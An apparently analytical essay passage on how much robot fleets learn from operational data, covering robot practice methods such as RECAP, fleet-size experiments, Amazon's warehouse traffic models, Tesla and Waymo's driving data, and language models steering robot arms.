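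Fleet owners compete on the variety of their data rather than the number of hours. Børnich's 10,000 robots could record as many hours as NVIDIA's whole video collection in under three days. The strongest case for a fleet is that these recordings would come from 10,000 homes and so cover many different scenes.

A fleet's recordings are also private, while NVIDIA has already published 100,000 hours of its video, which any rival can use. Other companies, such as Figure, are paying to film their own. None of this video comes from robots, and a company can collect it before building any.

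### Breadth within manipulation

In the scaling studies, physical data also gave the models breadth. This only partly fits the complement view, in which breadth comes from large-scale training and reliability comes from job recordings. Xiaomi's model worked in rooms it had never seen. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, GEN-1.5 used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it scooped the block up instead. Generalist found no similar use of a dustpan in the training data. Varied physical data can evidently teach a model to handle new physical situations, as Børnich expects.

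But all of these tests involved moving objects. They measured success at packing, folding, pouring or inserting, so the studies do not show whether the models also became better at programming, chemistry or planning a research project. Even if the curve were steeper or continued to a hundred million hours, it would only justify forecasting better manipulation from more manipulation data, and only if that data were as varied as the data in these studies.

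Xiaomi's training method is a small hint that the wider benefit is not automatic. One in ten pretraining examples was ordinary image-and-text data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* says this data was included to preserve the abilities of the underlying vision-language model. The developers were trying to keep the robot data from eroding those abilities.

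## What robots at work have taught their models

The scaling studies relied on recordings that people made for training. Several newer experiments instead trained models on robots' own attempts at a job, including the failures. A few of those robots were doing paid work, but most did realistic tasks in a laboratory, where staff reset the scene after each attempt. The robots became much faster and more reliable at the tasks they practised. There is far less evidence that practice at one job helps with another.

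Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that deployment will be the most scalable way to collect robot data. Like Beard, he expects the robots' useful work to more than cover the cost, and he thinks this data will eventually exceed the data on the internet. His company had begun commercial deployments only about two months earlier.

### The learning loop

Suppose a robot packs phones and chargers into boxes. Its model can learn from the job in seven steps:

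1. The robot logs each attempt. Physical Intelligence's two-armed robots record images from three cameras along with the positions of their joints and grippers.
2. Someone detects a failure, such as a charger that has jammed in its slot. So far this is usually a person watching the robot or checking the finished box.
3. That person takes control, frees the charger and hands control back to the model.
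4. Someone labels the attempt as a success or a failure. The log also keeps the robot's movements separate from the person's.
5. The developer retrains the model on the new recordings, usually mixed with older ones.
6. The developer tests the new version, ideally on robots that supplied none of the data.
7. The fleet receives the new version and starts logging again.

The loop of collecting data and retraining can run at very different speeds. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of attempts at a task before each retraining. *SOP* (2026) describes a fleet that streams its experience to a cloud server and receives updated models while it works. The 16 robots in Wang and colleagues' experiment received a new version of their model after every 50 training steps. Paying customers would probably want slower and more careful releases, because retraining sometimes makes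 a robot worse.

The loop also takes a lot of labour. People still do most of the detecting, correcting and labelling, and somebody has to keep the machines running. During the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a fault occurred in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted each affected robot automatically, so faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 would have a fault about every 13 seconds.

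### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 is the best-documented example of a model learning from robots at work. It began as a general robot model, built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The company then used a method called RECAP to have it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model, *π∗0.6* (2025), it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time by imitating demonstrations, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Human corrections help, but taking over from the robot is disruptive, and a person can't easily correct a movement that is only slightly slow. RECAP therefore also uses the outcomes of the robot's attempts.

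It is hard to work out which of a robot's movements caused an outcome. For example, an espresso machine has a detachable handle that holds the ground coffee. If the robot grips this handle at the wrong angle, it may fail several seconds later, when it tries to lock the handle into the machine.

RECAP deals with this by training a value function to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for a movement at step t is

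A(t) = V(t + 50) − V(t) − 50

where V is minus the number of steps that the value function expects to remain. The score A is called the advantage. Suppose the value function expects 3,000 more steps when the robot reaches for the handle. If it expects 2,900 after another 50 steps, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is +50. If the robot grips the handle badly and the estimate rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250. The bad grip gets a low score immediately, before the robot has failed at anything.

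The developers then choose a threshold for each task, usually so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. They add a line of text to each training example, marking its advantage as positive or negative, and train the model on all the examples. They mark every human correction as positive, whatever its score, because they assume that experts correct well. When the robot goes to work, its instructions always include the positive label. The training data contains many poor movements, but the model has learned to associate them with the negative label.

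Amin and colleagues measured speed as successful completions per hour, which rewards a robot for working faster and for failing less.

| Task | New attempts | Completions per hour | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Up 50% | Already near its maximum |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success still below 90% |
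| Espresso | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Doubled | About 90% at folding and at labelling |

The announcement also says that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with failures only halving, because a model that halved its failures to reach a success rate above 90 per cent must have started above 80 per cent.

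Only the box data came from a deployment site, a factory that used the boxes to pack chocolates. Completions per hour fell after the first round of practice there and doubled only after the second.

In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the starting model often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In the main text, Amin and colleagues credit practice alone, but their appendix lists more than 600 further attempts with human corrections, so it is unclear how much those corrections contributed.

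These gains are large for a few hundred attempts, and the training method mattered as much as the data. When the team trained on the same T-shirt recordings with two established reinforcement-learning methods, the robot completed far fewer shirts per hour. One of those methods, which gives little weight to poor attempts, produced a robot that succeeded reasonably often but folded much more slowly.

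The experiment compares the model before and after practice, so it does not show that the robot's own attempts are better than an equal amount of new demonstrations. It also produced a separate specialist model for each task. The success rate of around 90 per cent is still below Paxton's minimum of 97 per cent.

Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to define new behaviours, coaching to refine the robot's strategy, and the robot's own experience, which may become the largest source of data, to "perfect the behaviors". This is close to the view that data from routine work mainly makes a system more reliable at that work.

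### Training on recordings of mixed quality

Any working fleet records a mixture of good, slow and clumsy attempts, and a model that copies them all tends to average them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing each recording with text that gives the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the recording. At work, the robot's instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed faster than most of the training examples.

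To test this on T-shirts and shorts, the team ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30 per cent, the best 50, the best 80 and all of them. With the descriptions, each larger set gave a better model, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without them, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the model worse. Descriptions could therefore let fleet owners use much of the robot data they would otherwise have to throw away.

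π0.7 also trained on attempts by earlier models, including those that π∗0.6 made while practising. This partly explains how one general model could match the specialists: it had their recorded attempts to learn from. When the team left out all the robots' own attempts, performance fell on every task from the π∗0.6 experiments, and speed fell more than success. So experience from several separate jobs can improve a single shared model, as Skild's plan requires, at least when the model goes on doing those same jobs.

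Training on varied tasks helped with new ones. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on short, unfamiliar tasks dropped sharply. A model trained without a random 20 per cent did much better. The team did not test whether the robots' own attempts helped with unfamiliar tasks, and it kept attempts at those test tasks out of the training data. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks it had seen and 60 to 80 per cent at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

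A robot could also learn new tasks at work through coaching. A person talked a robot running π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a version of the model to produce these instructions itself. On five unfamiliar tasks, the robot performed roughly as well without a person as it had with coaching, and nobody had to teleoperate it. Customers could perhaps coach robots this way during ordinary work. But coaching only teaches the order of steps, so the robot must already know how to carry out each one.

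All these tests involved physical tasks, unlike an experiment in which a library robot's recordings improved a general model.

### What more robots add

A single robot's quirks are hard to separate from the effect of practice. Wang and colleagues used their 16 robots to train one model on eight tasks, four of them long jobs. On the long jobs, a model trained only to imitate demonstrations scored 0.68 out of 1, with partial credit for finished steps. Reinforcement learning on stored recordings, which included earlier failures, raised the score to 0.79. Four hours of work by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours, raised it to 0.91. RECAP reached 0.77 with the same four hours.

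So about half of the improvement came from using old data better. The other half required very little robot time, which suggests that a well-trained model can learn a lot from its first few hours on a job.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows the effect of fleet size most clearly, because each robot collected data for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet. Human corrections first raised average success on five tabletop tasks from 36 to 81 per cent, and the robots then practised without further corrections. The researchers tested each model 120 times on two robots that had contributed no data.

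| Task | Robots practising | Failures in 120 attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Unplugging a phone and plugging in its charger | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 25 | 2 |

After practice, the robots' average success rate was 97 per cent, about 17 percentage points higher than that of people teleoperating them. It would be hard to reach that rate by copying the same people.

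Practice with a fleet of eight robots made the model worse at stool assembly and phone packing, perhaps because the robots had too few successes to cover the different ways they failed. The model failed at phone packing 16 times in 120 with 16 robots, but only twice with 96.

These two results imply that failures fell as a power of new experience, with an exponent b of about 1.2, well above the 0.72 for the loosest peg in the simulations of imitation learning. An exponent that high would make a fleet's data very valuable. But one of the results includes only two failures, and chance in that result alone could put b anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9. The estimate also covers a single task and doesn't count the demonstrations and corrections used to train the starting model.

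Training on people's corrections scaled less well. With more robots, it stopped improving the model at phone packing and charging, and made it worse at stool assembly. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to supervise so many robots at once. If so, large fleets will depend on methods that learn from the robots' own attempts. RECAP is one such method, but the one-round version these researchers built did not improve the model at phone packing, where its score fell slightly, from 79 to 75 per cent.

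### Results from customers' sites

Customers' sites are the real test, but the published results from them are less detailed. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) released accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in American warehouses. At both companies, a person can take over remotely when a robot gets stuck.

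Weave and Ultra each compared two versions of the π0.6 model, one pretrained with the company's own data and one without. Weave's data halved interventions and cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent. With Ultra's data, its robots packed more items per hour. These comparisons separate the effect of the data from the effect of a better general model. Moving from the older π0.5 to π0.6 also helped both companies, so they gained from somebody else's larger training effort as well as from their own recordings.

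Neither company explains how it gathered its data. The recordings may include demonstrations that staff made on purpose, so the gains may not come entirely from operational data. Weave also doesn't say how many loads of laundry its test included.

Many other industry claims have no such comparison, as the table shows.

| Company's claim | What the company compared |
|---|---|
| Weave: half as many interventions | The same model with and without Weave's data |
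| Ultra: more items packed per hour | The same model with and without Ultra's data |
| Ultra: 96.4% autonomy over a full shift | Nothing |
| Xiaomi: success at fitting nuts rose from 90.2% to 98% | The same task about four months apart |
| Standard Bots: failures fall almost to zero within weeks | Earlier performance, without figures |

Although Ultra's claim lacks a control experiment, its robot probably did run for a whole shift with little help. If 96.4 per cent refers to time, a person operated it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. But a company that improves its robot over several months usually changes the cameras, gripper, workspace and model as well as the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the data contributed.

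### Fewer failures to learn from

In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Paxton calls the 98 per cent success rate of Xiaomi's nut-fitting robot "borderline production quality", provided the company can sort out what happens when the robot has to try again. The rate had risen from 90.2 per cent in four months, which means the failure rate halved roughly every seven weeks. At that pace, the robot would need another seven or eight months to reach 99.9 per cent.

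The pace may well slow down as failures become rarer.

| Success rate | Failures in 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed to record 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100,000 |

If robots' success rate rose from 90 to 99.9 per cent, their owner would need a hundred times as many robots to collect failures at the same rate. The remaining failures are also likely to have different causes. If ten failures have five causes, the developer has on average two examples of each, and Paxton points out that fixing one unusual case often takes a lot of data.

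Even measuring the improvement becomes difficult. A robot that succeeds 120 times in a row could still have a failure rate of 2.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 successes in a row. A fleet of a hundred robots that each make 1,000 attempts a day could make that many attempts in under an hour, whereas a laboratory with two robots and a person resetting the scene would need weeks.

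The arithmetic counts only failures, but robots can also learn from successes. The T-shirt result for π∗0.6 is good evidence. The robot already succeeded nearly every time, so it had few failures to learn from, yet two rounds of practice made it 50 per cent more productive. RECAP could distinguish quick folds from slow ones because its value function counts steps. The 96-robot experiment also relied on successes, since its model copied only successful attempts.

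Models can also learn from near-misses. When a robot drops a charger, picks it up and finishes the box, the recording of that success includes a mistake and its correction. A success label doesn't capture either, but a value function's estimate falls when the robot drops the charger and rises when it recovers.

Robots also start failing again when their work changes. Suppose a packing robot succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time with familiar products and 95 per cent of the time with a new one, and the new product makes up a twentieth of its work. In 10,000 attempts, it will fail about 25 times with the new product and 10 times with all the others. Robots in a warehouse whose stock changes every week could therefore keep learning from their failures for years, while robots that always fit the same nut to the same part could not.

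These replies weaken the claim that a reliable robot learns almost nothing. But most of what it learns from successes and near-misses is how to do its current job faster and more smoothly. Even when a new product arrives on a packing line, the robot's task is still packing.

### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon's mobile robots produce far more data than any of these fleets. On some floors they carry shelves of stock to workers, and on others they sort parcels into chutes. The company's researchers trained the *DeepFleet* models on logs of this traffic. The most accurate model used about 5 million robot-hours, roughly ten times the hours of recordings used to train GEN-1. A fleet of 200,000 robots working around the clock would produce that much in 25 hours.

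But each log entry records only a robot's position, the direction it faces, its destination and whether it is carrying anything. The robot can only move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The models also receive a map of the floor, but no camera images, force data or language. A central system assigns the robots' tasks, so the logs mostly show the traffic that results from its decisions.

To test how well the models predict this traffic, the researchers had each one forecast the next 60 seconds in a week of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training. The best model's predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, after an adjustment for differences in timing. It estimated the share of time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4 per cent. Amazon hopes to use such models to forecast jams, choose routes and reschedule work. The published tests cover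 only prediction, so they do not show whether using the forecasts makes warehouses run faster.

This skill is valuable to Amazon but very narrow. The data covers hundreds of warehouses with different layouts, in busy and quiet seasons, but all of that variety is in traffic. A model trained on it has no information about what a parcel looks like or how to pick one up.

Amazon also needed more compute to use the data it had. The researchers sized their models to fit the available hardware, and the best one had only 97 million parameters. Larger models made better use of the same data. For one design, the researchers estimated that a model with a billion parameters would need about 10²² FLOP and 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor traffic. They expected a small cluster of chips to finish the training in a few weeks, which Amazon could easily afford. Even so, the extra compute would improve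 only the model's predictions of warehouse traffic. Self-driving cars, which record camera images on public roads, are a better test of how much a very large fleet can learn.

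## Self-driving cars as the largest test of fleet learning

By August 2026, Tesla's customers had driven about 14 billion miles with the company's self-driving software switched on and a person watching the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven just over 300 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The size of the fleet did not decide which company succeeded first. Waymo offered driverless rides before Tesla did, and in autumn 2026 it was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla each week without a driver.

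Driving has had larger fleets for longer than any other complex robot task, so it is the best natural experiment on fleet learning. The experiment is confounded, because the two companies also differ in their sensors, maps, operating areas and attitudes to risk.

### What the two fleets record

Tesla sells car owners software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and navigates, and the owner takes over if it is about to make a mistake. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026). Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026) reports that nearly 3.8 billion of FSD's first 10.1 billion miles were on city streets. FSD passed 14 billion miles on 27 August, 24 days after passing 13 billion, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026).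 At that rate, Tesla's customers drive about as many miles with FSD in a week as Waymo's driverless cars have driven in their whole history.

Waymo's cars record more about each mile than Tesla's do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds of sensor: cameras that capture signs and traffic lights, lidar that measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses, and radar that tracks speed through rain, fog and dust. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, so the model has to infer distances that a Waymo car measures directly. But a Tesla running FSD has a driver, and when the driver takes over, the car can record when its model went wrong.

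Most miles are uneventful, so both companies have to pick out the useful ones. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, described 221 triggers that made customers' cars save a short clip and send it back. One was a disagreement between the camera and the radar that Teslas carried at the time. Waymo uses an AI "critic" to review millions of miles of driving a week for problems ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking, so that its engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Tesla therefore probably trains on only a tiny share of the 14 billion miles its cars have driven.

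### Which company went driverless first

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It has logged driverless miles since 2020, in cars that were either empty or carrying passengers. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen supervised cars. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's driverless total was 380,000 miles in late July 2026 and had passed 1 million by 3 September. By then, Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had driven about 700 times as many miles with it as Waymo's cars had driven by the start of 2020.

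In early 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said safe unsupervised driving would require 10 billion miles of driving data, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). FSD passed that mark in the spring, but *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year.

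The table compares the two driverless services in autumn 2026. The mileage comes from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, and Tesla's fleet size from Kothari. The number of cities Waymo serves comes from Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo's fleet size is the sum of Bloomberg's minimum estimates for each city, which Herger (2026) lists in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

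| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (best week up to late October) | 3.9 million (average for April to June) |
| Robotaxis | Over 1,300 | At least 3,600 |
| Where they operate | Mostly Texas and Florida | 14 cities |
| Safety monitor in the car | None during the miles counted here | None |

Tesla's driverless mileage is growing quickly. In one October week it drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, more than Waymo's spring average there of 406,000. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but it didn't say whether that included supervised miles. Its driverless total was about 2 million at the end of September. If all 10 million were driverless, the fleet must have averaged nearly 900,000 miles a week between then and the announcement, which is possible at the double-digit weekly growth that Tesla reported for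 the third quarter.

The crash figures are much harder to compare. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives Waymo's own estimate against human drivers. Tesla claims that cars using FSD have seven times fewer collisions than the American average, but that figure reflects the software and an attentive owner together, and Tesla acknowledges that differences in how crashes are reported could skew the average. Federal records listed 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis by mid-January 2026, or very roughly one every 57,000 miles. Most of those miles were driven with a monitor on board, and outsiders could not tell how serious the crashes were because Tesla had withheld the descriptions. By the end of September, the robotaxis had driven 2 million miles without a monitor, but serious crashes are so rare that even ordinary drivers might well have none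 over that distance.

### What else could explain Waymo's lead

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Waymo needed less data because of its sensors. Lidar, for example, may make it much easier to detect a pedestrian at night. Waymo says its 200 million miles show that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale, but all of those miles came from cars with lidar and radar. Tesla's robotaxis are a more direct test of whether cameras are enough, and their rapid growth counts somewhat against Waymo's claim.

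Waymo also gives its cars detailed street maps and serves only the areas it has prepared. Tesla attempted a broader task, since FSD has to handle almost any road an owner chooses. Data from its fleet seems to have helped Tesla build a system that drove tolerably in many places long before the company trusted it to drive unsupervised in any of them. This is a partial exception to the view that operational data mainly makes a system more reliable, probably because owners' journeys are so varied.

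Tesla's robotaxi service is much more restricted than FSD. When Tesla expanded its Houston service area in October, it had only 34 cars to cover the larger area, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo had over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area.

A company's tolerance for risk also affects when it chooses to remove the safety driver. One that accepts more crashes can do so with a worse model. Waymo runs a separate safety system that checks each path its model generates against physical limits and traffic laws. Regulators affect the date as well, and Kothari notes that Texas and Florida restrict driverless cars less than other states.

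Some cars in a customer-owned fleet have old computers. Tesla has not told shareholders how it will upgrade cars with an earlier version of its hardware. If those cars can't run its larger models, their owners can still supply data but may not benefit fully from the models trained on it.

With so many differences, the comparison can't show how useful each mile of data is, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the company with the most operational data will automatically be first. The better argument for Tesla's fleet is that it may allow faster expansion from now on. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, describes this as Tesla's bet. He sees some support for it in the British company Wayve, which also relies mainly on learning and once drove through 90 cities in 90 days.

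### Waymo's scaling study

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of data and compute, which comparing Tesla with Waymo can't do. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on 447,000 hours of Waymo's recordings, covering 5.6 million miles. Tesla's customers drive that distance in a little over three hours.

To keep the quality high, the team used only recordings of safety drivers driving by hand and excluded all semi-autonomous and fully autonomous miles. So even this study, the largest of its kind, provides little direct evidence about the operational data that a driverless fleet produces.

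The models received a simplified scene instead of camera images. It contained the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over the past 5 seconds. From this, each model predicted how eight of these road users would move over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets. At each budget, they compared larger models trained on fewer examples with smaller models trained on more. The best loss at each budget followed a power law plus a constant:

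L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is training compute, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute the developer adds. Some of that loss may exist because people drive unpredictably. The team suspects it also reflects the limited dataset, the simplified input and the overlap between training examples, so better data might lower it.

The best number of parameters, N, and the best number of training examples, D, grew with compute as

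N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues say model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data, where 1.5 is roughly the ratio of the two exponents.

They then tested whether a lower loss meant better driving. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. Some of the simulated traffic reacted to the car. This kind of test, called a closed-loop test, exposes compounding errors. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or much less distance than a human driver had.

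Failures fell as pretraining compute rose, following a curve much like the one for loss. This is encouraging, because earlier studies had often found that driving models with better predictions did not drive better. The team credits its controlled design, which changed only the scale of training. But compute varied by little more than a factor of 100, which the team warns is too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

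### Why a driving fleet needs more compute

These exponents imply that a company with more recordings needs disproportionately more compute to make the best use of them. Rearranging the formula for D gives C ∝ D^2.3, so doubling the data requires about five times the compute, and ten times the data requires nearly 200 times. Given the uncertainty in the exponent, the multiple for ten times the data could be anywhere from about 100 to over 400. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data equally, which means ten times the data requires about 100 times the compute.

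A company can use less compute by training a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends, and it may prefer a smaller model anyway because it runs faster in a car. Compute then grows only in proportion to the data, but each extra mile improves the model less. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found diminishing returns in a different simulator, where models trained by imitation nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes.

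Compute can't replace the recordings either. When trained with the same amount of compute, the best driving model has about 50 times fewer parameters than the best language model and needs far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is partly because most driving is repetitive, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. A company with enormous compute but few recordings would run out of useful examples, so fleet data and compute are complements in driving.

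Tesla's spending is rising despite the data its fleet collects. In the third quarter of 2026, its research and development spending rose 69 per cent to $2.76 billion, and its capital spending more than doubled to $4.73 billion. Much of this may have gone to factories and robots, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, lists AI among the rising costs that reduced Tesla's profit.

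The study also suggests a way for a smaller fleet to get more from its data. Some models were trained only on the movements of other road users, not Waymo's own car, yet they predicted that car's movements reasonably well. Ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Since a car constantly records other people driving, its data contains more usable experience than its own mileage suggests. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, though, so video from other cameras might be less useful.

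### What companies train on besides fleet data

Driving companies increasingly use compute to produce experience that their fleets have not had. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles. In its closed-loop simulator, other cars react naturally when the driving model brakes or swerves, whereas in a replayed recording they would keep to their recorded paths. Waymo can therefore use reinforcement learning to train the model on rare events, such as a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a motorway.

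Some simulators are themselves large trained models. Wayve's *GAIA-1* (2023) is a world model that generates video of how a drive might continue. Wayve found a scaling law for it too, and predicted its final performance from smaller models trained with less than a twentieth of the compute. Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It built the model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to simulate scenes its cars had never recorded, such as a tornado.

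Waymo also uses vision-language models for situations that call for general knowledge, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. It trained this part of its system with help from Google's Gemini. According to the description of Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a single Waymo Foundation Model now powers the driver, simulator and critic. Large models teach smaller ones that can run in the car.

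Waymo has driven more driverless miles than any other company, but it still uses knowledge from models that other parts of Alphabet trained at great expense. This suggests that hundreds of millions of miles on the road do not supply all the general knowledge needed for driving.

### Skill outside driving

No driving company seems to have published evidence that its fleet's recordings improved a model at anything other than driving. Tesla is the most likely to find such an effect, because it also makes a humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla has reused a good deal from its cars in Optimus, including their computers and camera-based approach to perception. In an October 2025 talk, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, presented a simulator that generates video for training the driving model and said the same methods carry over to Optimus.

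The recordings themselves have been less useful for this. A car's model controls steering and speed and is meant mainly to avoid touching anything, so its data contain almost nothing about grasping. They could help a humanoid judge distances or walk through a building without hitting people. For work with the hands, Tesla had to pay for new, purpose-collected data, as its rivals in humanoid robotics did, even though it had the world's largest driving fleet. In 2024 it advertised for people to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets for hours a day, and in 2025 Business Insider reported that it was moving towards filming workers with cameras mounted on their heads and backs.

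Tesla's cars did not learn to hold a conversation from their billions of miles of driving, so Tesla connected the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, to Grok, a large language model from another of Musk's companies.

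## What frontier language models can do with robots

Since September 2026, researchers have used language models to steer robots, going much further than Tesla did with Grok. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten models built specially for robots on several tests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the model learned to control robots in that run with little or no robot data, this is the best evidence yet that general ability comes from large-scale training.

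### From camera images to joint movements

A language model outputs text, so something has to turn that text into motion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe an arrangement for a simulated robot with two arms, which repeats four steps:

1. The model receives three camera images, the position of each gripper, the joint angles and the number of steps left. It also has a description of the task and a written record of the attempt so far.
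2. The model replies with a target, which specifies where one or both grippers should go, which way they should point and how far they should open.
3. Conventional software calculates which joint angles would put the gripper there, a problem called inverse kinematics, and plans a path. If the target is impossible, the software returns an error and the model tries again.
4. The robot follows the path, taking a new command 25 times a second. The software then reports how far the gripper ended up from its target, and the loop starts again.

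The language model is the only trained part of this loop. It has to estimate a block's three-dimensional position from flat images and write it as numbers. It gets no depth measurements, object coordinates or ready-made commands such as "pick up".

The alternative is to have the model write a program that controls the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared the two approaches on a real two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Across 20 fixed scenes, a program that GPT-6 Astra had written in advance succeeded 30 per cent of the time, and direct steering by the model succeeded 90 per cent. The program was good at finding the right object, but GPT-6 Astra had to anticipate every case when writing it, and it failed on almost every object with an unusual shape,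 such as a clamp.

Code seems to work better when the model can keep revising it. In October, Nvidia tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark. Song (2026) reports in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that the model succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3 per cent when it generated the actions directly. Dedicated robot models succeeded 51 per cent of the time.

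Before Astra, direct control hardly worked. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of several language models on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model completed 5.5 per cent of its attempts, and some completed none. None of the models tested on a simulated humanoid got it to stand up from the floor. The models did much better when they gave high-level orders to a controller that had already learned to walk or grasp.

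### Scores against dedicated robot models

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, and in early September its public leaderboard ranked 40 dedicated robot models. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in total. It succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time on average, ahead of all 40 models, the best of which, DM0.5, scored 19.3 per cent. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose results had risen steadily with more pretraining data, scored 13.9 per cent.

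The average combines five groups of tasks, and the models' strengths in them were almost opposite.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
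| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 13.9 | 0.9 |

GPT-6 Astra did best when the hard part was working out what to do. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, while no dedicated model ever completed that task. But it failed all 50 attempts at inserting tubes into a rack, where DM0.5 succeeded 59 per cent of the time. It built a tower only once in 50 attempts, and in one failure it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. In a game with tiles, it could pick the tile that matched its opponent's, but it never completed the task, which the best dedicated model completed 90 per cent of the time.

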